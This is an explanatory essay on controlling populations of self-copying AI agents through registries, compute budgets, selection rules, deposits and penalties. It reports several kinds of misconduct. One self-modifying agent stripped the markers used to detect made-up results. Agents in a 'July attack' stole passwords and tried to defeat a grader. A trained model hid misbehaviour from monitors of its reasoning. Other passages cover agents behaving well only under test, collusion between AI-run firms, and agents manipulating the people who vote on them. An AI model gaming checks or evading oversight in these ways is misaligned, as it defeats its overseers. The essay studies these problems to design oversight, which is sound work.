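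An independent registry would record each AI agent as a legal object tied to at least one legal person, such as a company. The object would carry a "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can read and apply. When the agent tried to act, the system would check the action against this document. The document could also refer to legislation and court decisions, so that each check used the law in force at that moment.

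AULA defines an AI agent to include a copy that an agent makes of itself, so its rules are meant to cover copies too. For example, the payroll firm could allow its coding agent to run up to 50 copies on the firm's own servers. If the system required registration before a copy started, it could refuse the fifty-first and record the attempt, whereas with registration afterwards an agent could launch thousands of copies before anyone objected.

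AULA provides for both numerical limits on copying and clauses that require interpretation. Software can easily apply a limit of 50 copies, but it might misinterpret a clause that allows copies only for "reasonable business purposes" thousands of times before a court heard a case.

AULA also includes a "legal kill switch", which withdraws an agent's authority but does not necessarily stop the program. A copy on a machine outside the system could keep running, and others would have to refuse to deal with it. Blycha and colleagues therefore want organisations to admit only registered agents, and suggest making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. That would make unregistered copies less useful, but the registry would still have no power to delete them.

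Whoever runs the registry could exclude a competitor's agents. Blycha and colleagues list control of the registry among their open questions, along with a formal threat model, legislation and empirical testing. They have described open protocols for parts of the system but have not shown that the system can control a population of agents that copy themselves.

### Competing for a fixed budget

Another way to limit a population is to control the computing power it needs. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe a system in which AI agents apply for computing power much as scientists apply for grants. Their company, Transformer Lab, runs the system, called Research City.

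The main participants are a few hundred "principal investigators", agents that keep an identity and a memory from one project to the next. They belong to labs, which share one pool of credit measured in dollars of computing. A person called the mayor controls the size of the pool but assigns no tasks. Credit reaches the labs in four steps:

1. The mayor publishes a call with a topic, a budget and a deadline, and sends it to chosen labs.
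2. Each principal investigator in those labs writes a proposal or explains why it declines.
3. Three AI judges score every proposal separately, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness.
4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants until the call's budget runs out, and unspent credit returns to the pool.

A funded investigator then directs a group of roughly 100 agents, so a grant is in effect permission to run more instances, although the investigator does not have to copy itself. An investigator that fails to win a grant keeps its identity and memory and can apply again, so the decision to keep an agent is separate from the decision to give it more resources. In the token market of Pilgrim and colleagues, by contrast, an agent that ran out of money disappeared.

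Asaria and colleagues report that labs have filed about 150 proposals and received a few tens of grants. People did not have to act between the opening of a call for proposals and the first reports. About 10,000 agents have done research in the system in total, though far fewer may run at once.

The mayor asked the labs to improve the early training of language models. Several labs studied a method that builds a large model from a smaller trained one. One lab found a small gain but could not decide whether to count the computing used to train the small model. Another lab later proposed rebuilding the experiment with that computing included, and reported that the method reached the same quality with about 30% less computing. Other labs tested the claim and did not all agree. No outside reviewer has yet assessed the papers, and Asaria and colleagues have not compared their system with unorganised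 agents on the same budget. The deployment shows that such a system can run, but not that review and grants improved the research.

The judging also needs work. The boldness judge gave scores about 12 points out of 100 lower than the other two. This would not change the ranking by average score if it marked every proposal down equally, but if it marked down unusual proposals more, the system would gradually fund safer ones. Asaria and colleagues note that scoring the same proposals again with a modified version of this judge could show whether it is too harsh or bold proposals are scarce.

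Early success could also bias selection, because investigators with good records may win more grants, which help them build better records, even if their first success was luck. Asaria and colleagues propose a lottery among proposals close to the funding line whenever the judges can see reputations. They also have to handle a large volume of proposals, because writing one takes an agent little effort. One small call attracted nearly 100 proposals.

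Applicants and judges can collude less easily if they never exchange messages. Agents that check other labs' results also have no contact with the investigators they check, and can win grants for finding errors. These rules might not prevent judges from favouring proposals that resemble their own reasoning, particularly if judges and applicants run on the same model. Asaria and colleagues accept that three judges are a minimum.

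### What a budget can limit

A budget cap has to apply to an agent and all its copies together. If an agent has 100 units of computing and each of its ten copies receives another 100, the group has 1,100 units, although no agent has exceeded its limit. If the parent has to divide its own 100 units among the copies, the total stays at 100 however many it makes. This follows the same principle as Shulman and Bostrom's rule that duplicates share one vote.

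Even a total cap does not fix the number of agents. A budget of 10,000 agent-hours can cover 100 agents for 100 hours or 10,000 agents for one hour. If the cost of running an agent halves, a budget in dollars pays for twice as many. A firm that wants to prevent a sudden jump in the number of agents therefore needs to limit both simultaneous instances and spending. Both limits would also help to contain unauthorised copies, since in Cadotte's source-sink model the number of these copies stops growing only when the permitted population stops growing.

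Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, recommend such limits as a general design principle. They would build systems from specialised agents, each with restricted abilities, permissions and resources. The agent that assigns work must also have limits, or it becomes the powerful general system that the design was meant to avoid. They expect these systems to have less general ability for the same amount of computing, but consider that loss acceptable.

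These caps work only while agents depend on the budget. An agent that earns its own money or steals login credentials can run copies elsewhere.

### Choosing parents by a score

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding system from 2025, keeps an archive of agents and adds new ones that still work, including some with low scores. Under its selection rule, an archived agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of offspring it already has.

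A simplified version of this rule divides each agent's score by one plus its number of offspring. An agent with a score of 50% and four offspring gets a weight of 0.1, while an agent with a score of 30% and no offspring gets 0.3, so the weaker agent is three times as likely to be the next parent. The rule gives the system a chance to find improvements that start from an unpromising agent. It also makes it harder for a single lineage to take over, which happened in most runs of the token market.

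The developers set a rule for which agents would be copied, so they did not have to approve each change to the agents' code. But the rule depended only on what the benchmark measured. In one experiment, the developers wanted agents to stop making up the results of software tools. One agent scored well by removing the markers that the developers used to detect made-up results. The selection rule worked as designed, but it favoured an agent that had interfered with the measurement.

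Developers could try to prevent this by including conduct in the score. In November 2026, two overlapping teams of economists each published a mathematical model of what might happen if they did. Because the two papers share a method and two authors, their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate teams would be.

### Rewarding agents that help people

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model agents that can either help people (an "aligned" action) or spend all their resources on their own replication (a "self-directed" action). Helping uses resources, so it reduces the number of copies an agent leaves in normal times. Each copy inherits its parent's probability of helping, and agents do not need to understand or plan any of this.

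Lo and Zhao find that selection can favour helpful agents when failures hit a whole lineage at once, for instance because its agents share weights or servers. If people prefer to restore agents that have helped them, a helpful lineage is more likely to recover. Selection would not favour helpful agents just for making people richer, because people's extra resources would benefit every lineage.

The following numbers are invented to show how this works. A shared failure occurs in one generation in five. The middle columns give the average number of successors per agent.

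| Lineage | Normal generation | Generation with a failure | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All self-directed | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10% |
| All aligned | 1.20 | 0.90 | 13% |
| 40% aligned | 1.68 | 0.42 | 27% |

Growth compounds, so the long-run factor is (normal figure)^0.8 × (failure figure)^0.2. The mixed lineage grows fastest because it does fairly well in both conditions, but 60% of its actions are still self-directed. If people cannot tell the two kinds apart and restore half of each, helping brings no advantage, and the fastest-growing lineage is entirely self-directed.

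In Lo and Zhao's model, helpfulness disappears if people's judgement falls below a minimum accuracy. Even perfect judgement can't preserve it once agents can restore themselves well enough. Population growth can also weaken the incentive to be helpful, because a team that can restore 1,000 copies could save most of a population of 1,100 but less than a tenth of a population of 11,000.

People may also stop judging agents, because judging takes time and everybody benefits from more helpful agents, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Even when selection preserves some helpfulness, the amount may be too small to prevent human decline. Lo and Zhao find that people have some protection if agents cannot recover without human help. A shrinking human population then weakens the agents too, and under the model's assumptions the agents cannot drive that population to zero.

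### When the judges make mistakes

Lo and Zhao also consider people who restrict the replication of agents they judge to be self-directed. They find that a harsher penalty can favour agents that only appear to comply or that evade control. Another invented example shows why. Without a penalty, helpful agents leave 1.5 successors, openly self-directed agents leave 2, and evasive agents leave 1.4 because avoiding the judges uses up resources. The judges identify 90% of the openly self-directed agents, wrongly accuse 10% of the helpful ones, and never detect the evasive ones.

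| Successors lost by an accused agent | Helpful | Openly self-directed | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| Half | 1.43 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| All | 1.35 | 0.20 | 1.40 |

Helpful agents do best only if the penalty removes between about 30% and 67% of an accused agent's successors. A weaker penalty lets openly self-directed agents do better, and a stronger one hurts falsely accused helpful agents so much that evasive agents do best. Better judgement does more good than harsher punishment in this case, because helpful agents would stay ahead even under the strongest penalty if the judges cut false accusations to 5%.

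Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) with a similar outcome. When training penalised misbehaviour visible in a model's reasoning, strong pressure led the model to hide the misbehaviour. The experiment trained one model rather than selecting among copies, so it supports the concern but does not test the population model.

Penalties may also work only temporarily. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpfulness gradually disappears after the restrictions end unless people continue to favour it in other ways. A developer whose agents behave well while it controls their copying could therefore wrongly assume that the good behaviour will last once that control ends.

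### Selecting on conduct as well as results

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies an agent that must sometimes choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, all copies face the same situation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, and only the copies that choose it reproduce.

In their main example, the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in 20%. An agent that always chooses the task has the best chance of success in any one generation. But if every copy does so, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. If a share $f$ of the copies chooses the task and each successful copy leaves $k$ successors, the long-run growth rate is

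$$g(f) = \ln k + 0.8\ln f + 0.2\ln(1-f)$$

Growth is highest where $0.8/f = 0.2/(1-f)$, so $f=0.8$. The lineage therefore grows fastest when the split among its copies matches how often the environment rewards each action. With three successors per successful copy, a lineage split this way grows by about 82% per generation, compared with 18% if 99% of the copies choose the task. Each copy in the faster-growing lineage succeeds only 68% of the time.

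The result describes which behaviour spreads, which may not be the behaviour people want. A customer would rather have an agent that recognises when conduct matters than a population that follows the rule 20% of the time. The model also assumes that copies face the same reward and that those that choose wrongly fail completely. If a firm kept some unsuccessful agents, selection would work differently.

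To handle conflicts between tasks and conduct, Brennan and colleagues prefer an agent that learns from experience how often people reward each action in each kind of situation. They call this process socialisation when the rewards reflect human judgement. In their comparison, an agent trained only on tasks eventually fails where conduct matters, and one that gives each goal a fixed weight can break a rule if the task becomes valuable enough.

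Judges who make mistakes would socialise the agent badly. Suppose a rule of conduct should take priority over the task in 20% of cases, but the judges miss half of those and reward agents for doing the task instead. Selection would then favour agents that follow the rule in only 10% of cases. Such mistakes can also weaken an absolute ban. If judges reward 1% of violations, the fastest-growing lineage commits the violation 1% of the time.

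Later training can also undo good conduct. As a simplified example, suppose an agent has seen people reward following a rule 1,000 times and then enters a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. If it counts all its experience equally, it would break the rule 10% of the time after about 111 contrary examples and half the time after 1,000. If it remembered only its latest 200 experiences, it would break the rule half the time after 100.

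A built-in prohibition avoids this problem because experience cannot change it. Brennan and colleagues recommend considering one when a single violation could end a deployment. But the agent will also keep following a mistaken prohibition. For the payroll firm, a fixed ban on launching copies outside its servers makes more sense than a fixed ban on all unusual code.

Brennan and colleagues tested parts of their theory on small neural networks. The results suggest that memory and the goal of training both matter, but they do not show that large language models learn how to behave in the same way.

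### What exists today

| Who decides | Proposal | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| A central human authority | Complete control of AI reproduction, from Müller and colleagues | A recommendation |
| Software applying legal rules | AULA, from Blycha and colleagues | A design with open protocols, still without empirical validation |
| AI judges with a fixed budget | Research City, from Asaria and colleagues | In use at one company, without outside review |
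| A rule based on scores | The Darwin Gödel Machine | Used in research experiments |
| People who judge conduct | Models by Lo and Zhao and by Brennan and colleagues | Mathematics, with small-network tests of the second model |

Only Research City and the Darwin Gödel Machine have put a selection rule for language-model agents into practice, and both govern agents that depend on their operators' computers. Neither these rules nor the other current proposals would control an independent copy of a downloadable model, because its owner can leave it unregistered, pay for its computing and ignore anyone else's judgement of its conduct. A future ban on releasing such models would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

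Bostrom and Shulman argue that society would need to monitor any hardware able to run digital minds, including privately owned computers, and such monitoring could reach these copies. To protect privacy, an AI inspector could search a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and discard its memory of everything else. People would have to trust the inspector and whoever defined the crimes, and nobody has built such a system. It would also have to cover a great many machines, because one of the models that copied itself in the Fudan tests was small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer.

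## Which rewards, markets and penalties keep interacting agents within the rules?

After choosing which agents to run, an owner can still influence their behavior by rewarding some actions and penalizing others. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules under which self-interested participants produce the result the designer wants. Several recent papers apply it to AI agents. Most offer proofs or designs, but one reports an experiment in which fines reduced severe collusion between AI-run firms from half of runs to about one in 18.

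### Paying a team that is hard to measure

Suppose the payroll firm can see roughly how much code its agents finish together, but not how much each contributed. It has to choose how many agents to run and how strongly to reward them. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) treats the two choices as a single decision.

In Ray's model, each of $n$ identical agents decides how many resources $e$ to spend on the work, at a cost to itself of $\frac{1}{2}ce^2$. The designer sees only the team's total output plus random noise with variance $G(n)\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ reflects how hard performance is to measure and $G(n)$ grows faster than the team. Each agent receives a fixed payment and a bonus $b$ for every unit of measured output. Agents are also risk-averse, to a degree $r$. Ray argues that even a machine without feelings can be risk-averse, because a few low payments could use up its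 budget and shut it down.

One more unit of effort earns an agent $b$ and costs it $ce$, so it stops at $e=b/c$. A bigger bonus therefore buys more work. It also makes the agent's income depend more on noise, and the designer has to compensate the agent for that risk. If a unit of output is worth $q$, the best bonus for a team of a given size is

$$b(n)=\frac{q}{1+rc\sigma^2G(n)}$$

Ray then lets the designer choose the team size as well. If $G(n)=An^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ above 1, the best choices are

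$$n^*=\left(\frac{1}{(\gamma-1)Arc\sigma^2}\right)^{1/\gamma},\qquad b^*=q\,\frac{\gamma-1}{\gamma}$$

The noise, the agents' costs and their dislike of risk all affect the best team size, but none affects the best bonus. For example, if $A=1$, $\gamma=2$ and $rc\sigma^2=0.01$, the designer should run ten agents and pay them half the value of their output. If the variance of the noise then quadruples and the designer keeps all ten agents, the bonus has to drop from half to a fifth of the value of output, and profit falls by 60%. If the designer instead cuts the team to five, the bonus can stay at half, because the smaller team is easier to measure and this exactly offsets the extra noise. Profit then falls by only 50%.

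The abstract of Ray's paper presents this as a general result, but it holds exactly only when the agents are identical and $G$ is a power function. For other shapes of $G$, the bonus still falls when measurement gets worse, but by less than in a team of fixed size. Copies of one AI model may fit these conditions better than people do. If the same measurement flaw inflates every copy's apparent output, the variance grows with the square of the number of copies, which gives $\gamma=2$. If the errors were unrelated, the variance would grow only in proportion to that number, and adding another agent would always be worthwhile in Ray's model.

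Ray also adds an AI supervisor that can spend resources to reduce the noise. The best bonus for the workers still doesn't depend on the noise, but the supervisor's bonus shrinks when performance becomes harder to measure, because the designer responds with a smaller team that needs less supervision. The supervisor can choose only how closely to monitor the workers. It cannot misreport what it finds or make a deal with them, so the model leaves out collusion between agents and their supervisors.

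The workers are also limited to choosing how much they work. They can't raise their measured output by deleting a failing test, so the model covers laziness but not rule-breaking.

Ray's result also assumes that agents adjust to what they earn, which is not always true of language-model agents. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market did not know about their payments, and those in the OpenAI incident were wrong about how OpenAI would score them. A firm that wants to use the result would have to tell its agents what they earn, or train them on those earnings, and then check that they respond. Ray leaves such tests to future research.

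### Markets with controlled borders

Ray's designer sets every agent's pay, but agents with different owners would have to bargain with each other instead. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. Its permeability is how much it and the outside world can affect each other. A sealed test market has almost no permeability, while agents that book hotels with ordinary money are part of the human economy.

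Such an economy can be designed deliberately or emerge by accident. The team expects it to be accidental and highly permeable unless someone intervenes. No single company can prevent this, because permeability depends on what everyone connects to the market.

In one of the paper's examples, two personal assistants try to book the same accommodation for the same dates. One gives way and the other compensates it in a special agent currency, which the assistant that gave way can later spend on something its own user cares about more. A separate currency would also act as a partial barrier between the agents' market and the wider economy. If regulators controlled the exchange of this currency for ordinary money, a crash among the agents would be less likely to spread. This concern comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share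 prices. But a complete barrier would make the market useless, because the agents need to book real rooms for their users.

A stable market could still be unfair. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Agents can negotiate far more often than people, so a small advantage in each deal could add up to a large one.

Three months later, most of the same team published a safety plan. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider the possibility that a group of specialised agents might together be able to do everything a person can, although no member could do so alone. They propose four layers of defence: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The market rules include:

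- **Taxes on harm to others.** An agent that adds text to a shared database pays a fee, which rises if the text mostly repeats what is already there.
- **Small charges for each interaction.** These discourage agents from flooding one another with requests.
- **Deposits.** An agent puts up money before a high-stakes task and loses it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence.
- **Reputation.** The market quickly excludes agents that breach trust and freezes their deposits.
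- **Lasting identity.** Each agent has an identifier tied to a legal owner, and so does any agent that it helps to create.
- **Audit records.** The market stores transactions and decisions in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
- **Conditional payment.** Software releases the money only after a check, which an AI judge performs if the work is too complex for a simple test.

In the monitoring layer, trained human overseers would have the power to intervene. Automatic systems would track signs of instability and look for stable clusters of agents that work together unusually closely.

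Tomašev and colleagues want certified agents to command higher prices so that careful agents don't lose business to careless ones. This requires buyers who will pay extra for safety, even though the harm from a careless agent may fall on someone else. If the database fee depended only on similarity to existing text, original nonsense would be cheap to add. The team accepts that each use would need its own way of estimating what information is worth.

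They would also keep the monitoring details secret so that agents cannot plan around them. The July attack suggests that this could backfire. Its agents did not know how OpenAI's grader worked, imagined a second check that did not exist, and spent days trying to defeat it. Secrecy may still be better against an agent that would exploit every published threshold, but nobody has compared secret and published monitoring rules in a working agent market. The plan is a proposal, and the team recommends starting with prototypes in narrow, well-controlled uses.

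### Three ways to grant authority

A market also needs a way to set how much each agent is trusted. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes basing trust on the agent's past work, *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) on tests of its behaviour, and *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) on the views of the people it affects.

| Basis of authority | What an agent can gain | How it loses authority | Support for the idea |
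|---|---|---|---|
| Past work (Chishti and colleagues) | Jobs, data and tools | Violations lower its score, and old successes count for less | A design with an invented scenario |
| Tests (Baxi) | A bigger budget and riskier powers, including creating other agents | Its certificate fades with time and lapses if anyone changes the weights | Proofs that rest on idealised assumptions |
| Stakeholders' support (Chandra and colleagues) | Computing power | Support falls too low at the end of a period | A formal model with proofs |

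#### Past work

A single reputation score can mislead because skill at one job may not carry over to another. Chishti and colleagues propose giving each agent a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. Every entry records the result and how strictly it was verified, so a success reviewed by an expert counts for more than one that passed an automatic scan.

In the paper's scenario, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate. A newer agent has completed only 50, but has also done 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate under expert review. A client needs an audit of software that handles $10 million. The client would choose the first agent based on an overall score, but the second based on the security cards.

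An owner could still have an agent build a good record through honest work and then cheat on a more valuable job. Keeping separate cards for different kinds of work prevents the agent from using easy debugging jobs to win a security audit, but not from using small audits to win a large one. The design could even make this strategy cheaper, because the framework asks for a larger deposit when an agent's record is uncertain. An agent with an established record therefore has a smaller deposit to lose when it cheats.

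An owner could also abandon an identity after a scandal and register the same agent under a new name. The owner benefits whenever the market treats a newcomer better than a known offender. The market could ask newcomers for larger deposits or start them on harmless tasks, but honest newcomers would face the same requirements. AI makes the problem worse because an owner can build up 100 records at the same time and abandon them one by one. Attaching reputation to the owner as well as the agent would make this harder.

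Chishti and colleagues list how to treat newcomers as an open problem. They also expect some agents to learn to pass standard tests without real competence, and some to collude with the verifiers who approve their work. They suggest assigning verifiers at random and having other verifiers repeat important checks. Random assignment makes it harder for an agent to choose a verifier that will collude with it, but it would not help much if most verifiers ran on the same model as the agent.

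#### Tests of behaviour

Baxi's scheme ignores how capable an agent is and looks at how reliably it behaves under pressure. The first of its three tests measures whether the agent still obeys its constraints when the text it receives is shortened. The second offers it invented facts with an air of authority, and the third puts it under pressure over ethical dilemmas. Each result gives the agent a level, and its permissions depend on the lowest of the three:

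$$\text{level}=\min(g_1,g_2,g_3)$$

Baxi limits an agent to the lowest of its levels, so an agent with levels of 4, 5 and 1 is limited to level 1. Baxi uses the minimum because, in earlier work on up to nine leading models, results on one test did little to predict results on the others. An agent needs a high level to create sub-agents. If it passes a task to a sub-agent, it is liable for the sub-agent's violations, and the sub-agent must also hold the level the task requires. This stops a trusted agent from passing its permissions to an untested one.

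Baxi convincingly proves that each agent's possible losses stay within the limit for its level if the market enforces the limits. Baxi's second theorem, that the economy as a whole never becomes less safe as it grows, is contradicted by a simple example. Baxi measures overall safety as average robustness, weighted by the money each agent puts at risk. Suppose an economy has one agent, with a robustness of 0.9 and $1,000 at risk. Ten agents with a robustness of 0.6 then join, and each puts $100 at risk, which is within its small limit. The total money at risk doubles, and average robustness falls from 0.9 to 0.75.

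The obvious way to game the scheme is to behave well only during tests. Baxi proposes changing the questions, auditing at random times, and using at least three different AI judges. These measures would stop an agent from memorising answers. They would be less effective against an agent that can distinguish a test from real work, which some models did in AISI's replication tests.

The ethics test also gives no points to an agent that is right to stand firm throughout the conversation, because an agent can score above zero only if it changes its position or becomes noticeably less confident. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which reasoned best in Baxi's study, both scored just below the pass mark.

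#### Support from the people affected

Chandra and colleagues consider a single deployed agent and the people it helps or harms. These people receive a special governance currency, and each can contribute some of it either to keep the agent running or to stop it. The effective support for a side with contributions $c_1, c_2, \dots$ is

$$S=\left(\sqrt{c_1}+\sqrt{c_2}+\cdots\right)^2$$

The square roots favour many small contributors over one rich one. Five supporters who give 4 units each have an effective support of $(5\times2)^2=100$. One opponent who gives 36 units, more than the supporters' combined 20, has an effective opposition of only 36. The agent may start when its net support passes one threshold, and it stops when its support falls below a lower one. More support releases more computing power, up to a safety ceiling that support cannot raise. The chips would enforce the result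 by running only with a signed licence that expires.

People can gain influence under this formula by inventing supporters. If the opponent split the 36 units among four false identities, their effective support would rise to $(4\times3)^2=144$, enough to stop the agent. Chandra and colleagues assume some other system ensures that each contributor is a distinct human.

Favouring broad support can also hurt a small group. If thirty users each give 0.05 units, their total of 1.5 units produces an effective support of 45, which outweighs the 36 from one person who has suffered serious harm and gives 36 units. Chandra and colleagues limit the scheme to agents whose effects are reversible, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

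Chandra and colleagues identify the central open problem as the risk that the agent might manipulate the people who vote on it. Economists designed this kind of funding rule for public projects, such as bridges, which cannot influence voters. An AI agent might flatter its users or mislead its opponents. It holds none of the currency, but people judge it partly by its record, so it could also behave well for several periods to win a larger computing budget. Chandra and colleagues do not expect a commercial developer to adopt the scheme purely for its own benefit, but they suggest that a regulator might require it or a cooperative might choose it.

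### Written rules and enforced rules

The best experimental evidence on penalties comes from a simulated Cournot market, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Firms earn more if they all limit output, but each can increase its own profit by producing more while the others hold back.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) replicates a 2024 experiment by Lin, Ojha, Cai and Chen in which agents divided the market between them without being told to. In the replication, two language-model agents each ran a firm that could make two products. One firm could make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. The agents could not exchange messages, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits, and they kept notes from round to round.

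Under the demand reported for the 2024 experiment, firms have an incentive to divide the market. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about $1,444 a round. If each gives up one product and acts as a monopolist in the other, it makes 60 units and earns $1,800, so collusion raises each firm's earnings by about $356 a round.

The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agents were told only to maximise long-run profit. In the second, their instructions also prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned them that they might be monitored.

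The third condition added an enforcement program that checked the public market data for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend a firm from the market for several rounds. A firm that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits that reduced its penalties. The rules were in a public file, and the program could apply only the penalties listed there. Every round, the agents received a notice of their status and advice on how to recover.

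Each condition had 90 runs, split equally among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers rated collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing each run with the competitive result.

| Result | No governance | Written rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
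| Market concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average rating in all six pairings. Written rules had mixed effects. The rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. The researchers conclude that prohibitions alone do not constrain agents trying to maximise profit. That fits their results, although they tested only one version of the written rules in one kind of market.

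The threat of penalties was not enough by itself. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so it worked more by intervening repeatedly than by deterring violations.

How much customers would have gained is less clear. The program monitored market shares and specialisation, the same two measures the researchers used to rate collusion, and its notices told agents to produce a wider range of products. An agent could therefore improve its rating by learning what the program looked for. By the demand figures above, a firm could also return to good standing while holding up to about 77% of a product's sales, compared with 64% under competition.

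Profits fell by 16%, which suggests that the agents did more than satisfy the monitor, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the fines. Prices and total output would better show the effect on customers, but the main results do not include them.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. Agents under enforcement received new feedback and advice every round, while those under written rules saw the same text throughout. A fourth condition, with notices but no fines, would show whether the fines mattered. The profits were only numbers in a prompt, so the agents may have treated the warnings as instructions rather than weighing up a loss.

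Real markets would be harder to police than this one, which had two firms, complete data and no private messages. The researchers recommend testing with more firms and open communication, and they warn that agents may learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds.

### When a penalty deters

For an agent that does weigh gains against losses, a penalty deters if the gain from breaking the rule is smaller than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty:

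$$\text{gain}<p\times S$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, and $S$ is the size of the loss. In the Cournot market, the gain from collusion is about $356 a round. The lowest fine takes 35% of the colluding firm's $1,800, or $630, so it deters only if the program catches more than 57% of violations. The highest fine takes the whole $1,800 and deters at a detection rate of just 20%. (This treats each round separately and ignores the warning that comes first.)

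The calculation works because each firm keeps its profits, cannot leave the market and has to pay any penalty. An instance of a language model, by contrast, may own nothing and may stop running within minutes.

Suppose one of the payroll firm's agents can gain computing time worth $100 by skipping its tests, and the monitor catches one violation in five. A fine has to exceed $500 to deter the agent, so the firm sets it at $600.

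| What the firm can take | Largest loss | Expected loss | Does it deter a $100 gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from an agent that holds $1,000 | $600 | $120 | Yes |
| Money from an agent that holds $50 | $50 | $10 | No |
| The agent itself, if its owner can replace it for $2 | $2 | $0.40 | No |
| A $600 deposit that the agent paid in advance | $600 | $120 | Yes |

Raising the official fine to $5,000 would not change the second row, because the agent still has only $50. Even if the agent were always caught, it would lose less than it gained. Economists see the same problem when a person or company is too poor to pay for the harm it causes.

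The third row is more specific to software. A fresh copy has the same weights and habits as the agent it replaces, but no debts and a clean record. The new agent learns nothing from the old one's deletion unless it inherits the old one's notes, which might include ways to avoid getting caught. Deletion would deter an agent that valued its own survival, but a safety scheme should not depend on that, and developers have good reasons not to train agents to fear being shut down.

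Agents that care about each other's success are even harder to deter. Suppose one stolen password would be worth $100 to each of 100 agents. An agent that searches for it has a 1% chance of finding it and a 50% chance of losing $50. A selfish agent expects to gain $1 and lose $25, so it doesn't search, but an agent that counts the benefit to the whole group expects to gain $100 for the same $25 loss, so it searches. Some agents in the July attack reasoned similarly when they risked their own tasks so that the others could learn about the grader.

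A penalty therefore has to take something that outlasts the instance, such as a deposit, a budget shared by the whole lineage, or the owner's money. The law could make the owner pay, which would give the owner a reason to supervise the agents. Deposits remove the need to pursue anyone for payment, but they tie up a lot of money. A firm running 100 agents with a $600 deposit each would have to set aside $60,000. If all 100 shared a single $600 deposit, the first fine would leave them with nothing to lose until someone replaced the deposit.

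If the overseer wrongly confiscates a $600 deposit in 1% of jobs, even honest agents lose an average of $6 per job. An honest agent that earns $5 a job would have to leave the market, while an agent that gains $100 by cheating could stay if the overseer rarely caught it.

Deposits also don't constrain an agent that doesn't need the market. The July agents got their computing power from OpenAI's test and their passwords from the public internet, and neither source would have required a deposit.
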